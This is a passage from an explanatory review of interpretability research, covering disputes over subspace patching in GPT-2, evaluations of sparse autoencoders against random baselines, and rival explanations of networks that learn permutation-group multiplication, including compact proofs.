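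They also distrust the margin as a measure because it can halve without changing the answer, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 wasn't close to a tie. On average it gave the right name odds of about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of that margin would leave odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads together send this signal, so one component that shifts almost half the margin has a large effect, even if it seldom changes the answer by itself.

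The reply is most convincing on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model produce "Rome", which would be little evidence of how the model stores the locations of landmarks. Wu and colleagues want directions trained on many examples and tested on new ones. The experiment on names did this, with new names, objects, places and sentence templates in the test set, so the criticism doesn't apply to it.

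They object as well to the check on how much activations vary along each part of a direction, since such patterns are only correlations.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the names experiment, they got almost the same results: accuracy was 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They followed the signal through layer 8 and found that accuracy rose from about 11% at the layer's input to 69% at its output, mostly because of the attention heads. So both groups think DAS can find a real direction in the residual stream, and neither thinks GPT-2 keeps the order of the names in the layer 8 MLP. They disagree about whether the MLP direction was a convincing false finding or an unsuccessful search.

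### Which units are natural

Both papers discuss a further complication with the small network. Its three hidden units are only one way to describe a three-dimensional space, and the network's arithmetic doesn't determine which description is right. Makelov and colleagues rotate the axes so that the mixed direction becomes the first unit. The network still returns x for every x, but the first unit now carries the signal, the second varies without any effect, and the third is dormant. The old third unit, which was the true route, has become a mix of a disconnected direction and a dormant one.

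One can also see this without rotating everything. Patching from 5 into 1 along the first unit minus the second gives (3, −2, 1) and an output of −3, a change of −4, whereas the equal mix gave +4. The first two units could therefore contain two copies of the signal that always cancel. Wu and colleagues describe the network this way, as computing x − x + x, and regard it as a legitimate case of several explanations fitting one network.

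Makelov and colleagues concede that an MLP could also contain two signals that cancel, and that they have no definition of the true explanation. They consider such cancellation unlikely for two reasons. First, directions of this kind appear even with random weights. Second, the same reasoning would imply that nearly every MLP between two communicating components takes part in the task, although most of them seem to do little. They also treat attention heads and MLPs as natural units, because the two tend to do different jobs. A rotation that made the MLP direction the true route would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of other components. Treating heads and MLPs as natural units is a reasonable assumption about how transformers are organised, but a patching experiment can't confirm it.

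A researcher can avoid part of the dispute by claiming only that changing this direction controls the answer, for which the patch is good evidence. She needs more evidence to claim that the model normally uses this direction to produce the answer.

### How later work has treated the dispute

Christopher Potts, who signed the reply, later took the worry seriously in a paper with Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They found that several popular interventions, including DAS, push activations outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. They call this shift harmless if it has no effect on later layers and pernicious if it activates a hidden route, though the classification depends on what the researcher claims. Changing activations along Makelov and colleagues' dormant directions always causes such a shift,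 since by definition activations don't normally vary along them. As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues penalise unusual activations while training the intervention. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this kept activations closer to normal without lowering accuracy.

It is still hard to tell the two kinds apart because, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason. Some researchers try to avoid the problem instead. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the advice to patch in the residual stream, and chooses subspaces for being nearly independent of one another rather than for the size of their effect.

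Choosing a direction by its effect may be a large part of the problem. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied why trained directions often change the output more than the whole activation does. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect, as in the small network, where the three effects are +4, −4 and +4. Standard DAS training rewards a larger effect, so it favours such parts. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. They suggest comparing every trained direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. On that comparison, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues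 accept looks somewhat inflated, at 140.7% against 123.6%.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, largely agree with Makelov and colleagues and treat the 2023 cases as one example of a wider problem. In their version, the error can arise when one direction separates the inputs, another steers the output, and the model doesn't connect the two. Neither direction has to be silent or disconnected from the output. With a slightly more flexible form of DAS, they made a small language model look as if it chose plural verbs for female subjects, as in "the woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English follows that rule. Since the steering direction may be active in normal use, a check for unusual activations could miss the error.

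Their other example could have fooled a careful researcher. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might represent the fact that 7 + 4 carries a one. Sutter and colleagues found a direction that seemed to hold this information, because patching it from a sum with no carry tended to lower the answer by ten, from 91 to 81. But when they ablated the two dimensions their method had picked out, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it hardly needed them to add. They note that other components may have compensated, so this is strong evidence against the direction but not proof.

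## Sparse autoencoders compared with random baselines

Sparse autoencoders search a model's activations for recurring patterns and produce a dictionary of thousands of possible features. Unlike probing and subspace patching, they don't require the researcher to choose a property first, such as the order of two names. Many recent newcomers to interpretability began with them. Nobody has a list of a language model's real features to compare the dictionary with, so researchers rely on indirect scores. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that these scores can be nearly as high for a random model, or a partly random dictionary, as for fully trained ones.

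### More features than dimensions

Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, represents each position in a text with 2,304 numbers at each layer. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer could hold at most 2,304 features. According to the superposition hypothesis, models hold many more by using directions that are only roughly at right angles. The features then interfere with one another, but only slightly when few are active at once.

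A model with two dimensions could have three features, with directions evenly spaced around a circle: "milk" at (1, 0), "law" at (−0.5, 0.87) and "tennis" at (−0.5, −0.87). An activation of (−2, 0) could come from law and tennis at strength 2 each. It could also come from milk at strength 1 and the other two at strength 3, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. If most features are usually inactive, the first explanation is more likely, since it uses fewer features.

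A sparse autoencoder applies the same preference to real activations. It approximates each activation x as

x ≈ b + z1·d1 + z2·d2 + … + zm·dm

Here d1 to dm are the directions in the dictionary, one per item, z1 to zm are the strengths of the items, and b is a constant. The encoder computes the strengths from x, and the decoder stores the directions and adds them up. Training adjusts both to reduce

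loss = squared distance between x and its reconstruction + λ × (z1 + z2 + … + zm)

Strengths can't be negative, so the second term is a penalty for using many items, and λ sets its size. Suppose λ is 0.1. A reconstruction with an error of 0.5 that uses two items, at strengths 3 and 1, has a loss of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. A more accurate reconstruction with an error of 0.1 that uses ten items, each at strength 1, has a loss of 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1, so training favours the first.

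Some newer designs limit the number of active items directly. TopK keeps only the k largest strengths for each activation. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some activations can use more items than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold that strengths must exceed. Matryoshka autoencoders learn concepts at several levels together, from broad to narrow.

The loss doesn't measure meaning or how the model uses its activations. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one item each and still explain nothing. The loss also favors using few items, which can distort real concepts. For example, a dictionary with separate items for "pig" and "mammal" would use both on the word "pig", because every pig is a mammal. If it learns "mammals except pigs" instead of "mammal", it needs only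 one. Similarly, an item for words that begin with S might miss an arbitrary 5% of them because more specific items are used for those words instead.

### How a language model labels the items

A dictionary for Gemma 2 2B can have 73,728 items, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models. In a typical procedure, a model reads up to 15 texts that strongly activate an item and writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". A second model gets this description and 100 new texts, half of which activate the item, and predicts which ones do. The item's interpretability score is the share of correct predictions, and guessing would give 0.5.

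In a variant called fuzzing, certain words in the texts are marked, and the second model judges whether the marked words activated the item.

A high score means the description predicts when the item is active. If an item responds only to the word "papers", the description "the word papers" will score highly even if the model doesn't use that information.

### Dictionaries for models that had learned nothing

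In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on versions of the same models with random weights. The first random version used the weights from before training. The second used new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, and the third did the same but kept the trained word embeddings. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, even if the word had appeared before.

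The fuzzing scores were least informative for the largest model, where the random versions' scores overlapped with those of the trained one, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions did relatively worse in small models, and Anthropic had found in 2023 that such scores distinguished trained from random single-layer models.

The high scores came from items that respond to single words, which are easy to describe. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one item responded to "trainers", another to "papers" and another to "Fest", as in the names of festivals. As with the untrained BERT, a word gets the same random pattern each time it appears, so the autoencoder can find the pattern. When the control removed this consistency, the high scores disappeared.

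Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each item's activity was spread over different words. In the trained model, the spread increased from layer to layer, and one item in a middle layer responded to phrases about economic development. The spread was generally lower in the random versions and didn't grow in the same way. Some of the trained model's items responded to many different words and still had accurate labels, so the dictionaries differed in a way the average score didn't show. But spread is only a rough sign of abstraction, since the control's items also responded to many different words and had no consistent meaning.

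On the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the researchers also trained a much cruder dictionary, with twice as many items as dimensions instead of 64 times as many, and only 4 items active at once instead of 32. Its labels got similar interpretability scores, even though it reconstructed the activations clearly less well.

### Tests with labelled concepts

SAEBench is a collection of eight tests for sparse autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues used several of these tests to repeat the comparison on the one-billion-parameter Pythia model before and after training. The sparse autoencoders for the trained model scored slightly higher on interpretability, and the gap was larger on some tests that use human-labelled concepts.

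In sparse probing, the researcher finds the few items most associated with a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trains a probe on those items alone. The trained model's dictionaries did much better. They also did better at removing spurious correlations. This test starts with a classifier like the one Marks and his colleagues built, which had confused profession with gender. The researcher deletes the items most closely linked to gender and calculates

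score = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If deletion raises accuracy from 60% to 80% and an unbiased classifier gets 95%, the score is 20/35, or 57%.

A third test, targeted probe perturbation, gave the opposite result, with the random model's dictionaries scoring higher. This test deletes the items for one category, such as dentists, and checks that only the probe for dentists gets worse. Karvonen and colleagues warn against concluding much from the scores, because the test measures changes in accuracy and the probes on the two models start from different levels. In sparse probing, for example, an ordinary probe on the activations was 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the random one.

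That warning also applies to results that came out as expected. Part of the trained model's advantage in sparse probing may come from its activations, with the dictionary adding little. Comparing a model's dictionaries with its own activations avoids this problem. The random model's dictionaries did about as well as, or worse than, individual numbers taken straight from its activations, so they added nothing useful.

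### Looking for 3,200 known features

Researchers can't count how many of a language model's real features a dictionary contains, but they can do this for artificial data whose features they chose themselves. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, about 20 of which were active in each activation. They gave the autoencoders advantages that nobody has with a real model by setting the dictionary size to exactly 3,200 items and the target to 20 active ones.

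The researchers graded the reconstructions by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always gives the average. They also compared each true feature with the most similar item in the dictionary and counted the feature as found if the cosine similarity was above 0.8.

In the simpler setting, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. TopK found 99.9% of the features, which the researchers attribute to its strict limit on active items.

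In the more realistic setting, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found only 7–9%, nearly all of them common. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so a dictionary can explain most of the variance while missing almost all the rare features. This is a serious weakness for anyone trying to detect unusual behaviour in a model.

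The reconstructions in the simpler setting need another explanation, since no feature was more common than the rest. With 3,200 directions to choose from in only 100 dimensions, some combination of 20 will come fairly close to almost any activation, even if no direction is correct. The encoder may mostly be learning to pick good combinations. Korznikov and colleagues suggest something similar for real models but say they haven't confirmed it.

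The artificial features were independent of one another, but real concepts tend to occur together. The researchers tested the same four designs on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again came closest to the true features.

### Partly random dictionaries on a real model

Korznikov and colleagues then trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. For comparison, they also trained three restricted versions, each to test whether a different kind of learning is necessary for a good score.

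- **Frozen decoder:** The directions are random and never change, but the encoder can learn when to use them. A good score means that the dictionary didn't need to learn directions.
- **Frozen encoder:** The patterns that activate each item are random, apart from a threshold that training can adjust, but the directions can change. A good score means that the dictionary didn't need to learn what its items respond to.
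- **Soft-frozen decoder:** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A good score means that small adjustments were enough.

The soft version came from observing ordinary training. After 5% of a JumpReLU run, the dictionary already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved.

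The table gives results for BatchTopK at a middle layer of Gemma, averaged over three runs. Causal editing measures whether someone can use the dictionary to change one fact without changing related ones, for instance by making the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one item | Probing, five items | Causal editing |
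|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In the paper's main comparisons, the best handicapped version for each measure scored 0.69 against the trained dictionary's 0.72 for probing, 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, and 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability. No single handicapped version matched the trained dictionary on every measure, and the one that did best at probing with a single item did worst at editing.

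The size of the dictionary partly explains the probing result. Among more than 70,000 items, some will correlate with sentiment by chance, much as some voxels in the salmon passed an uncorrected threshold. Guessing would score 0.50, so the frozen decoder kept 87% of the trained dictionary's advantage over chance.

The interpretability result is weaker than it looks because the score of 0.87 comes from the soft-frozen version, whose encoder was free to learn. The encoder determines when an item is active, which is what labels describe. When the researchers froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of items scored above 0.7. The near tie therefore shows that an item can have a good label even though its direction stayed close to a random one, but not that items with random triggers are just as easy to label.

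Directions described as "close to random" can still learn more than the phrase suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen dictionary has practically no chance of containing a direction that closely matches a given feature. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach about 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 could reflect a lot of learning. When the researchers tried stricter limits, scores fell but stayed fairly high. At 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 with such a feature, editing fell to 0.68 and probing to 0.64. This supports a weaker version of their claim, since the directions could learn little under that limit.

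The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely better. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama, every dictionary, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54, so the test could hardly have distinguished good dictionaries from bad ones.

Across all the models and layers, the fully trained dictionaries did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing. With only three runs of each, the other 19 comparisons don't show that the two performed equally well. The trained dictionaries were usually a little better, so the paper's claim that the baselines match them is not quite accurate. But doing a little better than a dictionary with random parts is a poor result for a method that researchers hoped would recover a model's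 own concepts.

TopK had found the most artificial features, but on Gemma its handicapped versions also scored close to it. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its earlier success was an artefact of the simple setting. That may be true, but they also argue that these scores can't show whether a dictionary has found real features, so the scores can't show that TopK failed to find them either.

A beginner who trains her own dictionary can realistically run these comparisons too. Each run took about 12 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, so training the dictionary and its three handicapped versions would take two days. Running everything three times, to see whether the gaps between them are stable, would take six days.

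### Practical tasks

People can judge a dictionary without knowing the model's true features if they use it for a task outside interpretability. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an attempt to build a detector for harmful intent in users' prompts that would still work on kinds of prompts that weren't in its training data. A dictionary could plausibly help, because if one item stood for harmful intent, a detector based on that item might ignore accidental properties of the training prompts, such as their length or style.

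The dictionaries did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also take much less compute. Because of this result and related work, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, some months before announcing its broader change of goals.

Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested probes built on dictionary items in other conditions that seemed to favour them. Sometimes there were few examples, one category was much rarer than the other, or some labels were wrong. The dictionary probes didn't consistently beat ordinary methods. Simple methods without dictionaries also worked about as well for finding spurious correlations and badly labelled datasets, where dictionaries had looked promising at first.

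*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same study, says the researchers wanted the dictionaries to do better than other methods and were repeatedly misled by promising results. Each time they worked hard on a competing method, the dictionaries' advantage disappeared. They also found that newer designs had lower reconstruction error but no matching improvement on the tasks they cared about.

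Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both this study and Google DeepMind's, so the two aren't fully independent. Both studies' results also concern dictionaries used for classification. A linear probe can use the whole activation, including the part an autoencoder leaves out, so it has an advantage when the researcher can specify exactly what to detect and has labelled examples.

### The case for keeping the dictionaries

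Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reasonably argue that the scores are flawed. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, and neither group claims that dictionaries of trained models contain nothing real. The measure of spread over words also showed a difference that the label scores did not. But if the scores are unreliable, earlier high scores are no longer good evidence for the method, and its defenders need new evidence.

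In SAEBench, dictionary items get higher interpretability scores than individual neurons or the directions in which activations vary most, although the score may not separate trained from random models well. A dictionary is therefore probably the better choice for someone who wants parts of a network that are easy to describe.

Among the autoencoder designs compared, Matryoshka did best on five of the eight tests within the usual range of active items. It reconstructed activations slightly less well than some others, so a researcher choosing by reconstruction alone would have passed it over. Most designs got worse at keeping concepts separate as their dictionaries grew, but Matryoshka generally improved.

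But the advantage in removing spurious correlations didn't appear in a smaller model, and Matryoshka was among the three designs that found only 7–9% of the artificial features. TopK did far better on the artificial features but not on SAEBench. The best design differs between the two kinds of test, and artificial features may be too unlike real ones to settle which design is best.

Dictionaries are most useful when the researcher doesn't know what to look for. A probe for harmful intent can't reveal other concepts in the model that nobody thought to label. A dictionary gives the researcher a list of candidate features to search for surprises. Once she has an idea, she can usually test it better with labelled examples and a probe.

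Google DeepMind's experiment didn't test this use, since the team knew from the start that it was looking for harmful intent. The work on spurious correlations and bad datasets came closer, but simple methods did about as well there. Marks's classifier of professions is a slightly different kind of success, because the researchers already knew that gender was the problem. Deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. The task was therefore easier than it had seemed, which makes the result weaker evidence about whether dictionaries would help with a harder one.

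An exploratory tool can be useful even if many of its suggestions are wrong, as long as someone checks them. Beginners may mistake these suggestions for findings because each one comes with a fluent label and a page of matching examples.

### Arriving late to a fad

Nanda warns newcomers about research fads, and his own team's work with sparse autoencoders shows how quickly a fad can pass. In August 2024 the team released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of sparse autoencoders that made the method much easier to try. Seven months later, the team made this line of research a lower priority.

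Suppose a student became interested in May 2024, when Anthropic published a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, and spent eight months learning the basics and choosing a project. She would have started the project in January 2025, when Heap and colleagues first released their results. If she was working on a new sparse autoencoder design with lower reconstruction error, she might have succeeded and found that experienced researchers no longer considered that progress.

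A beginner would also have been among the last to hear about the doubts. Published work on a popular method tends to be favourable at first, and unfavourable results may circulate informally or not at all. Google DeepMind published its negative results as a blog post because the team didn't think they would make a good paper. People inside such a team know that an approach is disappointing while outsiders are still reading the papers that made it popular. An established researcher can drop the method and keep her reputation, but a beginner may have nothing else to show for a year's work.

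Much of what she learned would still be useful, including how to collect activations, train probes and compare a method with simple alternatives. Nanda also encourages researchers to look for directions that others are missing, though a beginner may find that hard without a mentor. In his September 2025 guide, he still counts sparse autoencoders among the essential techniques, but he asks beginners only to write code that uses one, not to train their own.

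## One small network, several explanations: group multiplication

Sparse autoencoders are hard to grade because nobody knows which features a language model has. A researcher can avoid this problem by studying a tiny network that does exact mathematics, where she can list every input and work out every right answer. Two teams studied the same kind of network on the same task and published conflicting explanations of how it worked.

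### Clocks and bookshelves

The task comes from group theory. A group is a collection with a rule for combining any two members to get a member of the same collection. One member changes nothing when combined with the others, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The result of a longer combination must also be the same wherever the brackets go. The hours on a clock form a group under addition. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. Adding 12 changes nothing, and adding 7 undoes adding 5.

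The ways of rearranging five objects, called permutations, also form a group. If five books stand on a shelf in the order ABCDE, swapping the first two gives BACDE, and then swapping the second and third gives BCADE. The two swaps together make another permutation. Unlike in clock arithmetic, the order matters, because doing the swaps the other way round gives CABDE. There are 120 permutations of five books, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 ordered pairs of them.

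The network receives a pair of permutations, x and y, and has to work out which single permutation has the same effect as both together. It has one hidden layer, usually with 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network then scores each of the 120 possible answers, z:

score(z) = bias(z) + sum over neurons of u(z) × max(0, l(x) + r(y))

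Here l, r and u are tables of numbers that each neuron learns in training. The network trains on only some of the pairs. At first it memorises them, and much later begins to get the unseen pairs right too, a delayed improvement known as grokking. By then it must have some general method, and the two teams wanted to know what it was.

### The matrix explanation

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, built on earlier work about a network that did clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, the hour k corresponds to a turn of 30k degrees, and a 2×2 matrix can describe each turn. Multiplying the matrices for 9 and 5 gives the matrix for 2. To score a possible answer c to the sum a + b, the network can turn back by c hours and check how much rotation is left:

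score(c) = 2 × cos(30° × (a + b − c))

For 9 + 5, the answer 2 leaves no rotation and gets the highest possible score, 2. The answer 3 gets about 1.73.

Matrices can describe permutations too. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up a matrix for each input and multiplies the two in its hidden layer. It then multiplies the result by the inverse of each possible answer's matrix and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum, called the trace, is largest for the right answer, because the inverse of that answer's matrix cancels the product of the input matrices.

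In the network they studied most closely, the researchers found a set of 4×4 matrices and a set of single numbers, which are +1 if a permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The traces of these two sets explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores, and removing the rest did not hurt performance. The researchers also recovered the 4×4 matrix for the combined permutation almost exactly from the hidden layer. When they ablated this part of the activations, the loss rose from nearly zero to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for random guessing.

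This is better evidence than most interpretability findings have. It includes a prediction about the scores, a direct reading of the hidden layer and an ablation.

### The coset explanation

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that a typical neuron's input took only a few values, and that permutations with the same value had something in common.

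Of the 120 permutations of five books, 24 leave the last book where it is. Combining any two of these gives another of the 24, so they form a subgroup, a smaller group within the full group. Following each of them with a swap of the books in the first and last places gives 24 permutations that all move the last book to the first place. This shifted copy of the subgroup is called a coset. The 120 permutations divide into five cosets of 24, one for each place the last book can go.

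One neuron in their explanation helps to check whether two moves together take a book from place 5 to place 1. The first move takes it to some middle place. The second move takes it on to place 1 only if that is the place from which it moves a book to place 1. The neuron gives each possible middle place a value:

| Middle place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move takes the book from 5 to here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
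| Second move takes a book from here to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If the first move takes the book to place 2 and the second takes a book from place 2 to place 1, the values are −2 and 2, and the neuron stays at zero. If the second move instead takes a book from place 4 to place 1, the total is −4. The first book doesn't reach place 1 in this case, but the neuron turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect it. When either neuron is active, the network can lower the scores of all answers that would move a book from place 5 to place 1. There are 25 combinations of starting and final place, and knowing which to rule out is enough to identify the right permutation.

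Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects. The inputs to the vast majority of neurons were almost constant within the cosets of some subgroup. Removing the neurons that didn't follow this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks. The researchers also changed the networks in ways that should have helped, harmed or made no difference if their explanation was right, and the results were as expected.

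They then argued that most of the evidence for the matrix explanation fits cosets equally well. Apart from the +1 and −1 for even and odd permutations, they found no sign that the network looked up or multiplied matrices. For the 4×4 matrices, the trace is the number of books that a possible answer puts in the right place, minus one, so the right answer scores 4 and an answer with two books swapped scores 2. A network that counted the books in the right place would produce the same pattern of scores as one that multiplied matrices, so the match with the output scores doesn't show which explanation is right.

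Nanda had supervised the earlier study, and Stander and colleagues thank him for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending" him. Although they had every possible input, a small network and a well-understood branch of mathematics, they still found it very hard to be confident in their conclusions.

### What both teams missed

The two explanations turned out to be partial descriptions of the same structure. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 more of these networks and looked at how the neurons worked together. (The first author is Wilson Wu, not the Wu who replied to Makelov.)

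The structure is easiest to picture with four books instead of five. A regular tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces, has four corners. Every permutation of the books corresponds to a rotation or reflection that shuffles the corners. Chughtai and colleagues' matrices describe these movements. Each coset contains the movements that take a particular corner to the same place. With five books, the 4×4 matrices shuffle five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space.

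Wu and colleagues proved that if a neuron's input fits both the matrix and the coset descriptions, it must depend on where the permutation sends one such point, measured along some direction. They also found how the neurons combine. In the simplest case, each ordered pair of points has one neuron, so a set of five points needs 25 neurons, and all of them measure along the same direction. A possible answer's score then depends only on how it differs from the right answer. In clock arithmetic, for example, answering 3 to 9 + 5 would get the same score as answering 8 to 3 + 4, because both are one hour too late.

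This explained a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues: networks learn one of the two sets of 4×4 matrices for permutations of five objects much more often than the other. The more common matrices shuffle a set of as few as five points, while the others need at least ten. A complete circuit therefore needs at least 25 neurons for the more common matrices and 100 for the others.

Wu and colleagues also tested how strongly the earlier interventions supported the coset explanation by repeating them on networks that did arithmetic on a 53-hour clock. Because 53 is prime, this group has only trivial subgroups, so the coset explanation can't apply. The table compares average accuracy in the two studies.

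| Change to the network | Permutations of five objects | 53-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the tables for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Let neurons output the size of negative totals too | 100% | 99.88% |

The results match closely, even though the clock networks must use a different method. The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but passing them was weak evidence for it. The explanation needed a comparison with a case in which it was known to be false, just as a probe's accuracy needs to be compared with the accuracy of a probe on a random network, not only with chance.

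### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues wanted a test that a wrong or incomplete explanation would be unlikely to pass. They used compact proofs, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input.

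Trying all 14,400 pairs gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. Anyone can guarantee an accuracy of at least 0% without doing any work. A good explanation should make it possible to guarantee a figure close to the true accuracy with much less work than trying every pair. The procedure for the permutation networks has four steps.

1. A program reads the real network's parameters and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
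2. It calculates the idealised network's margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong answer. If the explanation is right, the margin is the same for every pair, so running the idealised network once is enough.
3. For each pair, it calculates a limit on how much the differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce this margin.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than the limit. The real network must get all of these right.

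If the margin is 10 and the differences could reduce it by at most 6, the real network still gives the right answer. If they could reduce it by 12, the program can't count that pair as correct, even though the real network may well get it right.

The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. Its speed advantage should grow with the size of the group. With the same number of neurons and ten times as many group members, trying every pair would take about 1,000 times as long, and the program would take about 100 times as long.

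But for roughly half the networks, the guarantee was 0%. The researchers inspected the networks and found that 45 didn't match the explanation. In some, the neurons didn't all measure along the same direction, and in others, some pairs of points had no neuron. For the other 55, the guarantee averaged 91.7%. The failed proofs revealed which networks the researchers didn't understand. Checking the earlier descriptions of individual neurons wouldn't have revealed this, because all 100 networks fitted them.

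The coset explanation got 0% for every network because it doesn't specify the neurons' values precisely enough, and the program has to use the worst case for anything an explanation leaves open. Wu and colleagues didn't build a separate program for the matrix explanation, which doesn't cover how the hidden layer carries out the multiplication. They report that they couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

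A guarantee of 0% doesn't show that an explanation is wrong. The coset explanation had identified something real, but its score also depended on how Wu and colleagues turned it into a program. They acknowledge that their version may have been unnecessarily pessimistic. Gross, who helped invent the test, also worked on this study, so he was using it to compare his own team's explanation with a rival's. A supporter of the coset explanation might have written a program that gave it a better score.

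### A success criterion that is hard to cheat

Despite that weakness, compact proofs solve several problems with the usual scores. A researcher can't raise the guarantee above the network's true accuracy by making her explanation more persuasive, because the guarantee must hold even when the explanation is false. She can also try many versions of an explanation and keep the best without creating a false positive, which she can't do with correlations or probes. Wu and colleagues did this with the step that sorts neurons into groups. But the 0.75 seconds doesn't include the time spent finding the explanation.

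The test also has a built-in baseline, which is trying every input. An explanation that saves no work over this contributes nothing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs partly because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple, and can be used to evaluate explanations found by other methods.

The proof guarantees accuracy, which may not be the property that matters. Wu and colleagues tried to guarantee a low loss, which depends on how confident the network is, but got no useful result. The method also worked poorly on a group of 60 permutations, where 78% of the networks didn't match the explanation.

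Larger models are much harder still. Gross and colleagues studied small transformers that receive four numbers from 0 to 63 and pick the largest. The networks do this by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. Their true accuracy averaged 99.92%. Trying all 64⁴ inputs (about 17 million) takes about four million times as much computation as a proof that uses some knowledge of the network's structure and guarantees 95% accuracy. Another proof needs only a sixteenth of the first proof's computation, but guarantees only 70%.

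The guarantee weakens because no explanation covers everything in a network. The unexplained part looks like noise, and unless the researcher knows how this noise combines across components, the proof must cover the worst case. Suppose 100 components could each shift a score up or down by 0.1. If the shifts are independent, they mostly cancel and the total is typically around 1. But the proof must cover the case where they all go the same way, for a total of 10. Gross and colleagues call these leftover effects "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a key obstacle. In a model with many layers, errors from one layer can also grow in the next.

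A proof also needs an exact statement of what the network should do. "Pick the largest number" is easy to state formally, but nobody has a formal definition of a helpful or honest answer. Researchers could still try to prove a narrower claim about a language model, but they would have to deal with the accumulated errors.

### When thousands of explanations pass

The dispute over permutations ended fairly well, because the two explanations were incomplete and a better one could fill the gaps in both. In other cases, complete explanations contradict one another but all pass the tests.

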